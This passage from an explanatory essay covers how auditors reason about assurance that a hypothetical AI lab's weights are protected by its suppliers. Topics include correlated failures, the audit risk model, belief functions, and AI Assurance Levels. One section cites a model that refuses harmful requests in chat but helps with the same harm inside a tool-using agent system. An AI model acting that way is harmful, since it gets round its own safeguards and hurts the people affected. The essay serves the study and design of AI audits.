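This is better than the 77 percent for independent failures, because more of the failures overlap. But if the auditor finds that one claim is false, confidence in each of the others drops from 95 to about 39 percent, because the shared fault may be the cause. If failures were independent, it would stay at 95 percent. L's auditor should therefore reopen every report that shares an auditor or a tool with one found to be wrong.

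Sharing testers, tools or records between reports is more harmful when L's auditor uses both reports to support the same claim. If two auditors each independently miss a serious weakness 10 percent of the time, both will miss it 1 percent of the time. If they miss it because they use the same faulty scanning tool, both will still miss it 10 percent of the time, and the second report adds nothing. Before counting two reports as two pieces of evidence, L's auditor should ask who did each test, with which tool and on whose records.

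### Why auditors don't put a percentage on reasonable assurance

None of these percentages comes from an auditing standard. PCAOB's *AS 1000* describes reasonable assurance as high but not absolute. The auditor reaches it by reducing audit risk, the risk of giving the wrong opinion on materially misstated accounts, to "an appropriately low level." According to IFAC's *International Standard on Auditing 200*, assessing this risk is a matter of professional judgment, not precise measurement. Two careful auditors can therefore reach different results, as ICAEW's *2 risk assessment challenges* acknowledges.

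One difficulty is the lack of feedback. Barrett and colleagues compare confidence in a safety case to confidence in a weather forecaster whose predictions of sunshine are right 19 times out of 20. The forecaster learns the result the next day, but an auditor who concludes that nobody copied L's weights may never learn whether that was true. Nobody can therefore work out how often such conclusions are right.

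Auditors can quantify part of their work. The PCAOB's audit sampling standard, *AS 2315*, mentions a risk of 5 to 10 percent that a sample makes a company's controls look better than they are. But sampling generally doesn't work for controls that leave no documents. IFAC also warns that more evidence may not make up for poor quality, so ten more letters from C's management might add almost nothing to the first.

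L's auditor could also borrow the sampling standard's rule for combining controls. If addressing a risk depends on two or more controls working together, PCAOB tells the auditor to treat them as a single procedure. L's cabinets need both a working lock and L's approval for each opening. If B's new lock works but B opens a cabinet without L's approval, the combined procedure has failed.

### The audit risk model

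Some financial auditors do use a formula to plan their work. In the audit risk model, which PCAOB explains in an appendix to its sampling standard, audit risk (AR) is the product of four other risks:

AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

The model is for errors in financial accounts, but L's auditor could adapt it to V's promise to delete tasks within 30 days. Suppose the auditor wants to be able to detect if V still has 1 percent or more of the old tasks.

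- **Inherent risk (IR)** is the chance that this many tasks would remain if V had no controls.
- **Control risk (CR)** is the chance that V's controls would fail to prevent or catch the problem.
- **Analytical procedures risk (AP)** is the chance that broad checks would miss it. One such check is to compare the size of V's database with the number of current tasks.
- **Test-of-details risk (TD)** is the chance that a search for individual old tasks would miss it.

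The auditor accepts an audit risk of 5 percent, sets inherent risk at 100 percent, and judges control risk to be 50 percent and analytical risk to be 30 percent. The search can then have a risk of 0.05 / (1 × 0.5 × 0.3), or about 33 percent, which requires checking about 110 random tasks. Without relying on V's controls or the database comparison, the auditor would need to check 299.

This is a sensible way to plan a search, but the PCAOB says the model is not meant to include every factor. The multiplication also assumes that the risks are independent. An engineer at V who switched off the deletion program could also have falsified the number of current tasks, in which case both the control and the comparison would fail.

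The appendix also assumes that mistakes unrelated to sampling are negligible. For L these may be the biggest risk, since they include searching the wrong database or accepting a false record. The PCAOB's current standard, *AS 1101*, still defines inherent, control and detection risk but gives no formula or numbers.

Srivastava and Mock, in *Audit Risk Formula with Mixed Evidence*, point out that the model is also limited to one assertion about one account and gives no proper way to combine the results for all the accounts. The model can help L's auditor decide how many of V's tasks to check, but not how to combine V's report with C's.

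### Belief functions and discounting a source

In ordinary probability, an auditor who gives a claim a 70 percent chance of being true must give it a 30 percent chance of being false, even if nobody has found anything wrong. *Flexible categorization for auditing using formal concept analysis and Dempster-Shafer theory* (2022) describes a line of research that objects to this because an auditor needs to distinguish a lack of evidence for a claim from evidence against it, and a single probability makes that hard.

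Rajendra Srivastava and Glenn Shafer proposed using belief functions. Srivastava and Mock extended their method to cases where some evidence supports a claim and some contradicts it. The auditor divides a total of 1 into support for the claim, support for its negation, and a remainder that the evidence doesn't assign to either.

The auditor discounts a source by multiplying its support by its reliability and moving the remainder to the uncommitted share. *An analytical model for external auditor evaluation of the internal audit function* uses belief functions to judge a company's own auditors on their competence, work and objectivity, and concludes that modeling how the three combine is essential. L's auditor could judge C's auditor in the same way and require all three. If each is rated 0.9, the reliability is 0.9³, or about 0.73. A report that would fully support a claim if fully trusted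 then gives support of 0.73 and leaves 0.27 uncommitted.

Here is how that might work for the claim that C promptly removes the access of administrators who leave:

| Evidence | For | Against | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| C's report, discounted | 0.73 | 0 | 0.27 |
| C's report, plus a check by L's auditor worth 0.5 in favor | 0.86 | 0 | 0.14 |
| C's report, plus a former administrator's statement worth 0.6 against | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.19 |

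To get the second row, the auditor multiplies the uncommitted shares, 0.27 and 0.5, and subtracts the result from 1. The third row uses Dempster's rule, in which the auditor multiplies each share of one source by each share of the other, discards the part where the sources contradict each other (about 0.44), and scales up the rest so that it sums to 1.

When a promise needs several claims to be true, the auditor multiplies together the support for each claim. L's auditor has no evidence either way on the memory protection, so that claim gets 0 for, 0 against and 1 uncommitted. The support for L's whole promise is then zero. If nothing contradicts the other claims, the support against the promise is also zero. This result matches the earlier decision to withhold a conclusion.

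Combining belief functions can overstate support when reports share evidence, as reports in a chain often do. *Metaprobability and Dempster-Shafer in Evidential Reasoning* (2013) states Dempster's rule for "distinct bodies of evidence." If L's auditor received two reports that both relied on the same log, the rule would count the log twice and raise the support from 0.73 to 0.93.

Dempster's rule can also give absurd results when sources strongly disagree, as the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed. Suppose two investigators are trying to establish which company's staff copied L's weights. One puts 99 percent on C and 1 percent on B, and the other puts 99 percent on L and 1 percent on B. The rule discards everything they disagree on and assigns 100 percent to B.

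The reliability figures are guesses, like the 95 percent in the earlier example. An auditor using ordinary probability could also show ignorance by giving a range, such as 75 to 95 percent. Belief functions still seem useful on a worksheet because they stop the auditor from treating an untested control as either safe or broken, but L's customers would learn little from a published score of 0.73.

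### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues describe their AI Assurance Levels by what an auditor at each level can see, can conclude and could still miss, rather than with probabilities.

| Level | The auditor's work | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Tests one system, typically for a few weeks, and takes the company's statements largely at face value | Practices that differ from the documents, and anything the company hides | $300,000–$600,000 |
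| AAL-2, moderate | Spends months on internal records, interviews and repeats of the company's own tests | Problems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Monitors the company for several years and can examine anything | Tampered hardware, or collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Verifies continuously, with evidence from the hardware and unannounced inspections | Completely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

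The costs are very uncertain. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

AAL-4 would require several audit teams with no shared dependencies, so that two auditors don't rely on the same faulty tool. It would also require destructive tests on samples of the hardware to look for tampering. AAL-3 would require detailed compute accounting, because auditors can't examine a training run they don't know about.

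### Safe parts and an unsafe whole

Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors," in which an auditor is right about one part of a company but draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. They describe four kinds, and each could happen at L:

- The auditor examines L's best-known model and misses a riskier internal one.
- The auditor tests a system correctly, but L later changes a filter or gives the model a new tool.
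- The auditor finds L's public service secure and overlooks the storage that holds the weights.
- The auditor finds each part safe, but the parts are unsafe together.

Their example of the last kind is a model that refuses harmful requests in an ordinary chat but helps with the same harm when it is part of a larger system that can use tools over a long period. L's cabinets are a physical example, because the controls B and C tested worked, but neither company controlled the cabinets.

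Conversely, a bad result in one report doesn't always make the overall promise false. A model with dangerous abilities may present little risk if the controls around it are strong. Similarly, if B left a cabinet unlocked but a tester showed that nobody could read anything useful from the machine inside, the weights might still have been safe.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) find a similar gap in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. They say that outside model tests, SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates strengthen separate technical claims, but they find little evidence that labs' assurance extends to the company as a whole. They propose that a lab's internal auditors review its models, the systems around them and its governance together, because controls at one level can make up for failures at another. Controls can do this only where they overlap, and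 C has no second control that would protect L's weights if an administrator could copy the memory.

### The level that a chain of letters can reach

Brundage and colleagues don't assign a level to a chain of letters and reports from a lab's suppliers, so the grading below is an inference from their descriptions.

If a chain consists only of letters from management, L's auditor will have tested nothing. The chain therefore falls short even of AAL-1, at which the auditor accepts many of the company's statements but also tests the system.

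Type 2 reports are better because another auditor has tested the controls over several months. If L's auditor also tests L's own systems, the chain could reach AAL-1. The months C's auditor spent at C would not be enough to reach AAL-2, where the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and a lead auditor coordinates any subcontractors and takes responsibility for their work. L's auditor takes responsibility for the conclusion but did not choose the tests at C, may never have seen the records behind them, and couldn't order the missing test.

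L's auditor could get closer to AAL-2 by reading the working papers of C's auditor, repeating some of the tests and checking the memory protection directly. More reports of the same kind would not be enough, even if they were all clean.

A chain without direct checks cannot reach AAL-3 or AAL-4. L's promise covers theft ordered by executives at C, who might also have the records altered, but AAL-2 auditors assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. The chain is therefore weakest against the attackers that L's customers may worry about most.

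### Three conclusions about L

Suppose C still refuses the memory test but gives L's auditor its records of departing administrators for July to September. The auditor checks every departure in those records and finds no late removals, but C has lost its access records for one week in August. The auditor could properly give a clean conclusion on a narrow claim:

> In our opinion, from January 1 to September 30, 2027, L encrypted every copy of the model's weights listed on its register before the copy reached C's storage. We found no unregistered copies in the places we searched. We could not test whether anyone at C could read the weights in the memory of C's machines, and we give no conclusion on that.

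The auditor tested the encryption at L for the whole period, so this claim doesn't depend on C's report.

A conclusion about departing administrators needs an exception for the lost records:

> Nothing came to our attention to suggest that C took more than a day to remove the access of any administrator who left between January 1 and September 30, 2027. This conclusion does not cover August 9 to 15, for which C had lost its access records.

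Limited assurance suits the evidence here because C's auditor checked only 25 departures from the first six months. Reporting the missing records as an exception is enough because they cover only one week and one control.

L's sales department might prefer a third version:

> Based on unqualified SOC 2 reports on L, C and B, we are 95 percent confident that nobody at C could read L's model weights between January 1 and September 30, 2027.

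This conclusion goes far beyond the evidence. The reports cover nothing after June, and none includes a test of the memory protection. The auditor also has no basis for the 95 percent figure. Even if each report were 95 percent likely to be right and their errors were independent, the chance that all three were right would be only about 86 percent. And if all three were right, C's administrators could still have copied the weights from memory.
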